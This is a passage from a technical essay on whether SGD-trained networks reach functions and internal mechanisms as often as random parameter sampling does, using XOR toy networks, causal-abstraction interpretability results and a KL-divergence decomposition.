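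Two older studies had sampled the weights of deep image and text classifiers using Markov chains, which spend time in each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Florian Wenzel and colleagues (2020) found that the samples' averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by SGD, unless the researchers artificially sharpened the posterior. Pavel Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a sampler that needed far more computation and got better predictions than SGD's without any sharpening. They traced most of the earlier problem to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. The averaged predictions of several SGD runs were fairly close to the posterior's, but still distinct. Both studies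 compared predictions averaged over many networks, which reveal little about how often each function comes up.

In the supplement to their 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues in the Oxford group still say that the match holds "to 1st order" for networks with typical settings. They argue that crediting SGD with generalisation itself would require showing that other methods find functions that generalise significantly less well. Peleg and Hein had shown this for 16 images. But their random sampler reached 83 per cent accuracy on a two-class task, so volume accounts for much of the improvement over guessing labels, and SGD for the rest.

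Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), describes SGD as approximately Bayesian for wide networks and examines where the approximation breaks down. One experiment trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and compared its errors with those of the matching Gaussian process. The two improved at similar rates until the training set reached a few thousand images. The network then began to improve faster, at about the point where feature learning became strong. The Gaussian process does not learn features, so it failed here as a stand-in for a random sampler of finite networks, which might have kept up.

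The thesis also includes joint work from 2025 on Boolean data, using a simplified network with discrete weights that corresponds exactly to logical formulas. Random draws are much more likely to produce functions with short formulas than functions with long ones. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks the weights, strengthens that preference and improves generalisation. Training with weight decay may therefore favour simple functions more than their volume alone would predict. The work compared the complexity of functions and how well they generalise. Its formulas describe the internal computation of the simplified network only.

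In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with one layer and about 215,000 parameters. It learned addition modulo 67 from half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers. They sampled one network from the region with the most volume at its level of training loss, and trained another with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Both got every test pair right, but their weights were very different. One difference was in the query matrix, which helps determine what information the network combines. Its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses, was 96.8 in the sampled network and 2.2 in the trained one. After both had also memorised 500 random examples, the sampled network still got about 95 per cent of the original test pairs right, and the trained one about 75 per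 cent.

This is the only volume-sampling study described here that examined the weights. It compared just one network of each kind, so it can't show what is typical, and a difference in rank doesn't necessarily mean that the networks add in different ways. But it does show that networks can agree perfectly on the test set and still have very different weights.

Tasks like this one raise another problem for the match. Networks learning modular addition often grok, fitting the training data long before they generalise. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, by some of the same researchers, reports that gradient-based training can get stuck at solutions that fit the data but don't generalise, and that high-volume states have an especially large advantage here. If training stopped at the first epoch with no training errors, as it did in the original experiments, SGD would probably end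 at functions that random sampling rarely produces.

### Where the match holds

Almost all the evidence on function frequencies still comes from the original experiments. They support a close match for wide, fully connected networks on easy two-class image tasks. Those networks were trained on thousands of images from a standard initialisation, and training stopped soon after they fit the data. There is less evidence for convolutional networks and LSTMs, and only the small Boolean experiment directly checked the match against randomly drawn finite networks.

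Outside those conditions the match is unproven or false. It fails for finite image classifiers with a few dozen training images and good initialisation, and the binary networks still showed a clear gap at 600. Alexander and colleagues say that even the weaker volume hypothesis, which concerns only generalisation, is an open question for wide and deep networks. For transformers, the evidence is accuracy comparisons on small models, and no one has tested the function-level match in language models of the size now in use.

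## What counts as an internal mechanism

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns outputs. To draw conclusions about mechanisms, we need a standard for when two networks work in the same way. That standard has to compare more than outputs, or networks with the same outputs would have the same mechanism by definition. It also can't require identical weights, because almost no two training runs would then share a mechanism.

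### Four levels of comparison

Two networks can match at four levels. A match at any level in this table implies a match at the levels above it.

| Level | What the two networks share |
|---|---|
| Answers on tested inputs | The same labels on a fixed, finite set of inputs |
| Answers on all inputs | The same output for every possible input |
| Mechanism | The same intermediate steps and causal organisation between input and output |
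| Exact weights | The same number for every weight and bias |

The "functions" in the sampling experiments belong to the top level. A pair of tiny networks shows how far apart the levels are. A single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, but two hidden ReLU units can, and in more than one way:

- The counting network has a "count" unit, ReLU(a + b), and a "both" unit, ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is the count minus twice the value of "both".
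- The two-case network has an "a only" unit, ReLU(a − b), and a "b only" unit, ReLU(b − a). Its output is their sum.

Both networks output 1 on (0,1) and (1,0), and 0 on (0,0) and (1,1). On (0.5, 0.5), the counting network outputs 1 and the two-case network outputs 0, so they match on the four tested inputs but not on all inputs. If inputs can only be 0 or 1, those four are the only possible inputs, and the networks match at the second level too.

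The two networks still compute their answers differently. The counting network adds the inputs and cancels the result if both are 1. The two-case network has one hidden unit for each input pattern that requires the answer 1, and each unit is active only on its pattern.

### Equal behaviour, different processing

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem with people, whose answers they could record but whose thinking they couldn't see. David Marr, who studied vision, separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and what physical hardware carries out the algorithm. *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) notes that Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson proposed parallel schemes. Marr's second question is the one about mechanism. His third question, about hardware,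 fits artificial networks less well because the same weights can run on many different chips.

Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also run the same program, going through the same intermediate states using the same basic operations. On binary inputs, the two XOR networks are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

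Which operations count as basic depends on what the system can do in a single step. Pylyshyn called the set of these operations the functional architecture, and LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* describes it as the source of the primitive operations that algorithms are built from. In a neural network, the obvious candidate for a basic operation is the action of one unit, but a researcher could equally choose the action of a whole layer or a group of units. Pylyshyn concedes in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition*, that which operations are primitive depends on the theory, and that he has no necessary and sufficient conditions for being primitive.

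With human subjects, the evidence for strong equivalence has to be indirect. Pylyshyn's examples include reaction times, what people say while thinking aloud, and children's subtraction mistakes, which seemed random until researchers explained them with a large set of detailed rules. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that no such evidence can decide between rival computational models unless the states in the models correspond to types of brain state. Researchers who study artificial networks are much better placed, because they can read and change the value of every hidden unit.

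Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known example of systems that behave alike but process information differently. Block imagines a list of every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything typed so far, then types the next line. The list would be far too long to build, but in principle the machine could converse sensibly on any subject for an hour just by looking up strings. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, so two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them behaves intelligently.

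Ben-Yami's reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This dispute is about what makes something intelligent. Both sides can accept that looking up a stored reply is a different process from working one out, and a definition of mechanism requires only that distinction.

Block also warned against reading too much into such differences. He imagined Martians who behave just like humans but whose minds work differently. One species might reason directly with English sentences, while the other first translates them into a logical language. He argued that it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. Similarly, two networks can have different mechanisms without either being defective.

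Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply these ideas to neural networks. On their account, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. One part directly affects another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Finding information inside a network doesn't meet this test. Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters into a pond and reading the word they spell from the ripples. Someone with good enough instruments might be able to do this, but that wouldn't show that the pond uses the word for anything.

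### Differences that should not count

Some changes to the weights don't change the computation in any way that matters. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights, but every unit still receives the same inputs and affects the same later units. A layer of 1,024 units, the size used in the main sampling experiment, has about 10^2640 possible orderings. If each ordering counted as a separate mechanism, "mechanism" would mean little more than "list of weights".

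Rescaling is similar. Multiplying a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights by 4 makes its value four times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 exactly cancels the change. The unit still responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on later units, and only the scale differs.

As a working definition, two networks have the same mechanism at the level of single units if we can pair their hidden units, rescaling each by a positive factor, so that every intervention on one network's hidden units has the same effect on the output as the matching intervention on the other's. Holding a unit at zero is a convenient intervention because rescaling does not change zero. The table shows the effect of this intervention on the two XOR networks, counting any output above 0.5 as label 1.

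| Network | Unit held at zero | Labels on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Resulting function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | none | 0110 | XOR |
| Counting | count | 0000 | constant 0 |
| Counting | both | 0111 | OR |
| Two-case | none | 0110 | XOR |
| Two-case | a only | 0100 | b and not a |
| Two-case | b only | 0010 | a and not b |

No way of pairing the units makes the results agree, so the mechanisms differ.

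Other changes are harder to classify. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes two that leave a network's output exactly the same. One adds a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. The new unit responds to inputs, but changing its value doesn't affect the output, so it plays no part in the mechanism. The other duplicates a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. Holding one copy at zero now removes only half of the original unit's effect, so the networks no longer match unit by unit, though they do match if the two copies count as one part. Any claim that two mechanisms are the same or different therefore has to specify whether the parts are single units, groups of units, or combinations of their values.

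### One product, many factorisations

Braun and colleagues studied two-layer linear networks, which have a hidden layer but no ReLU or other non-linear step, and are simple enough to solve completely. With one input, one hidden unit and one output, such a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 3 and then 2 multiply the input by 6, as do 6 and 1, 12 and 0.5, and infinitely many other pairs. In these three examples, the hidden unit's value is 3, 6 and 12 times the input, but the output is always 6 times the input.

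With one hidden unit, this freedom amounts to rescaling (and flipping signs), so it doesn't create new mechanisms. More hidden units allow much more. The network then computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

so replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input. The hidden layer's values do change, because Q can mix the units together.

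Suppose a network copies two inputs, p and q, to two outputs. It could use one hidden unit for p and another for q. Or one hidden unit could hold p + q and another p − q, with the output layer recovering p as half their sum and q as half their difference. Setting one hidden unit to zero destroys only one output in the first network but damages both in the second. The networks give the same outputs on all inputs, but their mechanisms differ at the level of single units. If the parts of a mechanism can be linear combinations of units, the mechanisms match, because each network's hidden units are linear combinations of the other's.

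Braun and colleagues worked out every setting of the weights that minimises the training error in a two-layer linear network. They compared hidden layers by measuring how similar a layer's responses to each pair of inputs are. The training task placed almost no constraint on these similarities. In one demonstration, the network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy, and they chose weights for which the hidden responses formed the shape of an elephant when plotted.

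Requiring the network to do well on new data doesn't remove the freedom, and neither does requiring it to withstand random noise in the inputs. Requiring it to withstand noise in the parameters does. The one-unit network shows why. Let the input be 1, and add independent random errors with mean zero and variance s to both weights. With weights 3 and 2, the output is (3 + e₁)(2 + e₂), and its average squared distance from 6 is

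(3² + 2²)s + s² = 13s + s²

With weights 6 and 1, it is 37s + s². The smallest possible value is 12s + s², which occurs when both weights are √6 or both are −√6. Noise in the input has the same effect in all these cases, because the network always multiplies the input by 6.

In general, the average error under parameter noise depends on the size of the hidden responses plus the size of the output weights. The solutions that minimise this total all have the same table of similarities, which the training data fully determine. But rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the similarities, so these solutions can still differ by a rotation. For example, the sum-and-difference network, suitably rescaled, is a rotation of the plain copying network. Even the most robust solutions can therefore differ in what individual units do.

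The similarity table is an imperfect measure of mechanism. Rescaling a single unit changes the table but not the mechanism, and a rotation can change what happens when one unit is held at zero without changing the table.

Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a non-linear network. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units on MNIST, then adjusted its weights until its hidden responses to 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before. The experiment shows only that the labels permit such a solution, since ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce it. The linear results are limited in the same way because they describe which solutions exist without assuming anything about how training finds one. If gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, as much research suggests,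 it might avoid most of the strange solutions. But that conclusion would rest on a fact about training as well as on the function the network learned.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre of the image, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel draws the picture, which therefore shows all of the network's outputs. A hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as an image, showing how strongly the unit responds at each pixel.

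One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing parents for the next generation from 15 candidates at a time. An evolutionary algorithm changed the networks' weights and gradually added units and connections. Visitors had no fixed target, and the skull's ancestors were symmetric, and later face-like, long before they looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by SGD to reproduce the skull, and the resulting image looked identical.

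The group compared the networks by drawing the activity of every hidden unit and by varying individual weights to see how the picture changed.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network's hidden layers contained an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or make an eye wink while leaving a recognisable skull, whereas changing one in the SGD network almost always broke the symmetry and distorted the picture in no meaningful way. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results, as did SGD networks built only from ReLU units.

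The SGD network might be just as orderly as the evolved one, but in combinations of units instead of single units. The copying example shows that this can happen. Kumar and colleagues considered it unlikely here, because many of the hidden patterns were fine-grained and looked nothing like a skull. They also redrew the hidden activity using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of units that vary most, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The SGD network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

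This is good evidence that one architecture can produce the same set of answers through very different internal organisations. The evidence is limited because the group judged the organisation largely by eye, and each network had only a single image to reproduce. The group also compared SGD with evolution guided by people, so the comparison doesn't show how much two SGD runs would differ, or how much volume either kind of organisation occupies.

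Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are similarly disorganised. They note, for example, that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. This is weaker evidence than the skull because the answers themselves differ. A single mechanism sensitive to wording could also produce the mistake.

### Whether there is a fact about the algorithm

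All this assumes that a network has a definite mechanism. The machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose doubts that there are objective, determinate facts about which algorithm a network runs, at least if "algorithm" means something distinct from the network itself, such as a logic circuit or a Turing machine. She raised this doubt in a dispute about whether AI systems might come to deceive their developers. If she is right, it makes no sense to ask how much of parameter space each algorithm occupies.

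The two-case network gives her view some support. On binary inputs, one could describe the network as a lookup table with two entries, as the formula "a and not b, or b and not a", or as the absolute difference between a and b. All three are accurate, and nothing in the weights singles one out.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, use a test called causal abstraction that demands more than accurate description. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's hidden states can be mapped to the algorithm's intermediate variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. In the usual intervention, an interchange, the researcher runs the network on one input and replaces part of its hidden state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. The researcher then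 makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which they agree.

The counting network passes this test for the algorithm "OR and not AND", with the count unit standing for OR and the "both" unit for AND. On the input (1,0), "both" is 0. Replacing it with 1, its value on (1,1), changes the output from 1 to −1, and so the label from 1 to 0. The same swap in the algorithm leaves OR true and makes AND true, so the answer also changes from 1 to 0. The network and the algorithm agree on the label for every other possible swap of these units, so the accuracy is 100 per cent.

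Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this pick out a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units each so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations, meaning ways to assign a logic gate to each of its units, for a total of 45,543. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, and both algorithms fitted.

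The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

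The circuit counts overstate the difficulty somewhat. A part of the network that can compute XOR on its own may not be the part the whole network relies on, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. But the 159 mappings had already passed a test based on interventions, so loose criteria for circuits can't be the only problem. Méloux and colleagues also ask whether having several incompatible explanations matters, since all of them might be good enough if the goal is to predict or control a network.

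Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, attack causal abstraction more directly. They proved that if the map from hidden states to variables can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as strings of text can.
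- No hidden layer loses any information about the input.
- Every hidden layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if a hidden layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough map can recover that input, calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated, and select a hidden state that leads to the required output. The researcher then credits the network with calculations that the map performs.

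Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. Their test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose one. With a flexible non-linear map, language models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent, although they couldn't do the task.

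Unlike the flexible maps, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared during fitting. So simple maps that work on new cases seem to reveal something about the network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how simple a map has to be.

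Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, conclude that two hidden layers that look different under a restrictive method of comparison can count as the same under a more flexible one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, list "Interpretation vs. Truth: The Ontology Question" as an open problem.

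### What interventions can still settle

Two networks can differ in mechanism even if, as the sceptics argue with good reason, not every network has one true description. Holding the "both" unit at zero turns the counting network's function into OR, and no comparable change to the two-case network does the same. Anyone can check this without deciding what to call either algorithm. In discussing Kumar and colleagues' work, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly points out that two representations can be equivalent under observation and still differ under intervention.

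Even the most flexible map cannot remove some differences between networks. On binary inputs, both hidden units of the two-case network are zero for (0,0) and for (1,1). The algorithm "OR and not AND" must distinguish these inputs, because AND is false for (0,0) and true for (1,1). No map can recover a distinction that the hidden layer has lost, so the two-case network cannot implement that algorithm. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that hidden layers lose no information. The counting network instead loses the distinction between (0,1) and (1,0).

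Differences between large networks are probably rarely this clear-cut. Sutter and colleagues argue that the hidden layers of language models preserve nearly all the information about the input, so comparisons between them have to restrict the interventions and maps in some way. The choice of restriction is partly up to the researcher, and different choices can give different results, as they do for the two copying networks. But once the restriction is chosen, the comparison has a definite result, because a network's labels under a fixed set of interventions are as definite as its ordinary labels.

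Mechanisms defined in this way can also have volumes. Each setting of the parameters gives one list of labels under intervention, so each list has some probability under random initialisation, just as each function does. For XOR networks with two hidden units, the counting network's list and the two-case network's list come from separate regions of parameter space, and both regions count towards the volume of XOR.

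## Why equal function probabilities leave mechanism open

A function's volume is the sum of the volumes of all the mechanisms that compute it. The sampling experiments compared sums of this kind, and two sums can be equal even when their terms differ. Matching function probabilities therefore don't show how often SGD finds each mechanism.

### The missing premise

The inference from functions to mechanisms has four steps:

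1. SGD reaches each common function about as often as random sampling does.
2. Random sampling reaches each function in proportion to its volume.
3. Random sampling also reaches each mechanism in proportion to its volume.
4. Therefore SGD reaches each mechanism in proportion to its volume.

The experiments support step 1 under the conditions where the match holds. Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of volume, once a researcher has chosen which differences between networks count as differences in mechanism. Step 4 doesn't follow, because none of the other steps concerns how often SGD reaches each of the mechanisms that compute the same function.

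Let P stand for probabilities under SGD training and Q for probabilities under random sampling, in both cases among networks that fit the training set S. P(f) and Q(f) are then short for P_SGD(f|S) and P_B(f|S). A network's mechanism m determines its labels on the tested inputs, so

P(f) = Σ P(m) and Q(f) = Σ Q(m)

where each sum runs over the mechanisms that compute f. Within a function, each mechanism has a share: P(m|f) = P(m)/P(f) under training, and Q(m|f) = Q(m)/Q(f) under random sampling. Step 4 needs these shares to agree as well as the totals. There are arguments that volume should govern the shares too, but they rest on how SGD moves through parameter space, and counts of functions can't confirm them.

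### Functions that agree only where tested

The single threshold unit is the simplest example. Suppose an experiment tests the unit only on the inputs (0,0) and (1,1), and it outputs 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The output equals a on both inputs, but four different functions produce these same outputs.

| Function | Outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Volume | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
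| AND | 0001 | 1/48 | 1/7 |
| a alone | 0011 | 2/48 | 2/7 |
| b alone | 0101 | 2/48 | 2/7 |
| OR | 0111 | 2/48 | 2/7 |

The experiment would report one function, "output equals a", with a volume of 7/48. Mingard and colleagues call this kind of merging a "coarse-graining" of the functions on the full input space.

Now suppose that the training set is the single example (0,0) with output 0, and the test set is the single input (1,1). Half of the parameter space fits the training example. Sampling randomly from that half gives output 1 on (1,1) with probability 7/24 and output 0 with probability 17/24. A trainer could also output 1 in 7 runs out of 24, but with a network that computes AND in each of those 7 runs. The test results would match perfectly. Yet among networks that output 1 on (1,1), four in seven of the random sampler's would also output 1 on (1,0), compared with none of the trainer's.

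Testing (0,1) and (1,0) would expose the difference, but testing more examples from the same source might not. If a and b always have the same value in the available data, even ten thousand test examples will only repeat (0,0) and (1,1). Similarly, if every photograph of a cow in a collection shows grass and no other photograph does, a network that detects grass and a network that detects cows could produce matching labels for the whole collection.

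### Splitting the divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, separates what the experiments measured from what they left open. For two distributions over the same outcomes x, it is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

which is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

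The joint probability of a function and a mechanism is P(f,m) = P(f) P(m|f), and the same holds for Q. The logarithm of the ratio therefore splits into two parts:

ln[P(f,m)/Q(f,m)] = ln[P(f)/Q(f)] + ln[P(m|f)/Q(m|f)]

Averaging both sides under P gives the chain rule for divergence, a textbook result that appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes on information theory:

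KL(P(f,m) || Q(f,m)) = KL(P(f) || Q(f)) + E_P[KL(P(m|f) || Q(m|f))]

The left side is the total difference in mechanisms between the two methods, since a network's mechanism determines its function. On the right, the function term measures differences in how often the methods reach each function. The mechanism term measures differences in how often they use each mechanism to implement a given function, averaged over the functions that training finds.

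The function term is zero for the trainer that always finds AND. If each function on all four inputs counts as one mechanism, the divergence within "1 on (1,1)" is ln 7, or about 1.95 nats, because the trainer gives probability 1 to AND, which has a share of 1/7. The output on (1,1) is 1 in 7 out of 24 runs. If the shares agree whenever that output is 0, the mechanism term is 7/24 × 1.95, or about 0.57 nats.

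The sampling experiments give evidence only about the function term. They recorded only a string of labels from each training run, and the Gaussian process used in place of random sampling has no hidden units, so neither P(m|f) nor Q(m|f) can be recovered from the counts. Even the function term is known only roughly. In the main run, about 2.3 per cent of the trained networks computed functions that never appeared among the posterior draws. Estimating Q from the counts gives zero for these functions, which would make the divergence infinite. The true divergence depends on probabilities too small to measure with a million draws.

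### Why a mismatch proves more than a match

The mechanism term is an average of divergences, so it can't be negative. It follows that

KL(P(f) || Q(f)) ≤ KL(P(m) || Q(m))

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same rule to the outcomes of two distributions never increases the divergence between them. A network's mechanism determines its function, so two distributions of mechanisms diverge at least as much as the distributions of functions they produce. The weights in turn determine the mechanism, so the distributions of weights diverge at least as much as those of mechanisms.

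The inequality implies that if two methods reach functions at different rates, they must also reach mechanisms at different rates. The converse does not follow, so two methods that reach functions at the same rates may still reach mechanisms at different rates.

A mismatch between the functions that SGD and random sampling produce is better evidence about mechanisms than a match is, because no mechanism computes two different functions. In the experiment with 20 per cent randomised training labels, about three-quarters of the SGD runs ended at functions that the random sampler never produced. A finite random sampler with the same function frequencies would therefore not have produced the mechanisms of those trained networks either. In Peleg and Hein's experiments with 16 training images, SGD was far more accurate than the random sampler, so the two must have differed in functions and therefore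 in mechanisms.

In the modular-addition experiment described earlier, a sampled transformer and a trained one both got every test pair right, although their weights were very different.

Valle-Pérez and Louis, two members of the Oxford group, had proved a version of the inequality in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020). They showed that the divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the divergence between the corresponding distributions over parameters. They added that it is easy to construct cases where the parameter divergence is high and the function divergence is low, because many parameter settings compute the same function.

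Suppose a trainer matches random sampling except that it always puts two particular hidden units in the same order, whereas random sampling produces both orders equally often. The distributions of weights then differ by ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but every function and every mechanism occurs as often as under random sampling. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) also uses the swapping of units to explain why the divergence between weight distributions generally doesn't equal the divergence between function distributions in Bayesian neural networks.

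The inequality helped Valle-Pérez and Louis predict how many errors a network makes on new data. Their upper limit on the error rate falls with the relevant divergence, so working with functions can tighten the limit but never loosen it. The limit depends on P(S), the total volume of the functions that fit the training set, on the number of training examples, and on the chosen confidence level, but not on how that volume divides among mechanisms. They compared it with the errors of trained networks across 19 architectures and five image datasets, and it tracked the effects of the data, the architecture and the size of the training set fairly well. This supports the volume-based explanation of generalisation, but the limit would have matched the errors equally well if SGD had strongly preferred some mechanisms over others with the same outputs.

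SGD and random sampling could still produce each mechanism with the same probability. A rule can discard information without hiding any of the difference between two distributions. The MIT notes give the example of a Gaussian distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Both are symmetric about zero, so a number of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative under either one. Replacing each number with its absolute value therefore discards the sign but leaves the divergence unchanged. Similarly, SGD might divide each function's probability among its mechanisms just as random sampling does. The mechanism term would then be zero, and the inference's conclusion would be true even though its premises are not enough to establish it.

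### Two mechanisms for XOR

In the example with two tested inputs, further tests could reveal what the trainer had learned. In a slightly larger network, the problem can remain even after we test every possible input.

The network has two hidden threshold units that each receive a and b, and an output threshold unit that receives the hidden values, h₁ and h₂. A commenter under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* considered having a computer enumerate the conditions on the weights for a network of this shape, but worked through only the single unit, by hand. The single unit's volumes are enough to solve the XOR case because the three units have separate parameters. If all nine parameters are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the probability of any combination of gates is the product of the gates' volumes.

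No threshold unit can compute XOR or its negation, so the output unit has to use both hidden values. A threshold unit that uses both of its inputs computes either AND or OR, possibly with one or both inputs negated, which leaves two cases to check.

Suppose first that the output is an AND of two gates, after any negations are applied to them. Both gates must output 1 on (0,1) and (1,0), since XOR does, and the only threshold gates that do are OR, NAND and constant 1. XOR outputs 0 on (0,0) and (1,1), so at least one gate must output 0 on each of those inputs. Of the three candidates, only OR outputs 0 on (0,0) and only NAND outputs 0 on (1,1), so the two gates must be OR and NAND.

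Suppose instead that the output is an OR of two gates, after any negations. Neither gate can output 1 on (0,0) or (1,1), so each must be constant 0, "a and not b" or "b and not a". One gate must output 1 on (1,0) and the other on (0,1), so the two gates must be "a and not b" and "b and not a".

This network can therefore compute XOR by two mechanisms. An OR-and-not-AND network checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. A two-case network checks separately for each case in which only one input is 1. Each mechanism has four versions, because each of the two hidden units can compute either its gate or the gate's negation, as long as the output unit compensates. The table lists the probabilities of these versions for one order of the hidden units, in multiples of 1/48³.

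| Mechanism | h₁ | h₂ | Output gate | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-and-not-AND | OR | NAND | h₁ AND h₂ | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 |
| OR-and-not-AND | OR | AND | h₁ and not h₂ | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| OR-and-not-AND | NOR | NAND | h₂ and not h₁ | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| OR-and-not-AND | NOR | AND | h₁ NOR h₂ | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| Two-case | a and not b | b and not a | h₁ OR h₂ | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Two-case | a and not b | b implies a | h₂ implies h₁ | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
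| Two-case | a implies b | b and not a | h₁ implies h₂ | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| Two-case | a implies b | b implies a | h₁ NAND h₂ | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |

The totals are 14 for OR-and-not-AND networks and 28 for two-case networks. The hidden units can also come in the opposite order, which doubles these totals to 28 and 56. XOR's volume is therefore 84/48³, or about 1 in 1,317. One third of the random networks that compute XOR are OR-and-not-AND networks, and two thirds are two-case networks.

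If inputs can only be 0 or 1, the two mechanisms give identical outputs on every input. Their hidden layers still differ, as they do in the two ReLU networks for XOR. An OR-and-not-AND network gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same hidden activations, while a two-case network does this for (0,0) and (1,1).

This count treats a gate and its negation as the same part, because a NOR unit carries the same information as an OR unit, with 0 and 1 exchanged. It also ignores the order of the units. Méloux and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting two explanations of a network as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and only place it in different parts of the network. If a gate and its negation counted as different parts, XOR would have eight mechanisms, none with a share above 16/84, or 19 per cent. A function's volume therefore determines even less about the mechanism when mechanisms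 are defined more finely.

A hypothetical trainer could produce every function on the four inputs exactly as often as random sampling does, but always compute XOR with an OR-and-not-AND network. Among the networks that compute XOR, its distribution over mechanisms would diverge from random sampling's by ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. No amount of counting functions could distinguish this trainer from one that splits its XOR networks between mechanisms in the ratio 1:2. The example uses hard-threshold units, which ordinary gradient descent can't train because their outputs jump between 0 and 1 with no slope to follow.

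### Shares depend on the prior

The 1:2 ratio comes from the uniform distribution over the parameters. The volumes of the four possible output gates add up to 7/48 for both mechanisms, so only the hidden gates affect the ratio. OR and "a and not b" each have twice the volume of AND. The volume of OR times the volume of AND is therefore half the square of the volume of "a and not b" (2 × 1 against 2 × 2).

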